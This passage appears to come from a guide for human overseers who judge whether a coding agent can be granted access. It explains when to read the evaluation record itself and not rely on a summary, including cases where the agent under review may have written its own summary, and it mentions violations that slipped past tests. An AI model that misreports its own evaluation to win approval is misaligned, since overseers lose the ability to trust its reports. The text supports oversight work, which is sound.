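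This version has about 200 words, five times as many as the original, but takes less than a minute to read. It shows the overseer that the tests don't establish safety on long tasks, and that the real choice is probably between refusing access and granting it for short tasks. That choice depends on whether a risk of up to 1% is acceptable and whether live systems resemble the tests. The summary rightly leaves both judgments to the overseer.

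### When to read the record instead

An overseer should send a summary back if it changes the question, the burden of proof or the options, since a program can fix those in seconds. The overseer should go to the record itself in any of these cases:

- A quotation or link fails. One failure is enough, because the others came from the same process.
- The summary can't fill in an entry that could decide the case, such as the violation rate on long tasks.
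- Two opposed summaries would lead to different decisions.
- The agent under review, or someone who wants it approved, produced the summary and nobody independent has checked it.
- A wrong decision would do serious harm that nobody could undo.

An overseer doesn't have to read the whole record. For the coding agent, they could start with the logs of the 3 violations that got through and the dissenting review. Reading these would take about two hours if each log has 10,000 words. An overseer who can't spare two hours can still apply the burden of proof and refuse access until someone has read them.
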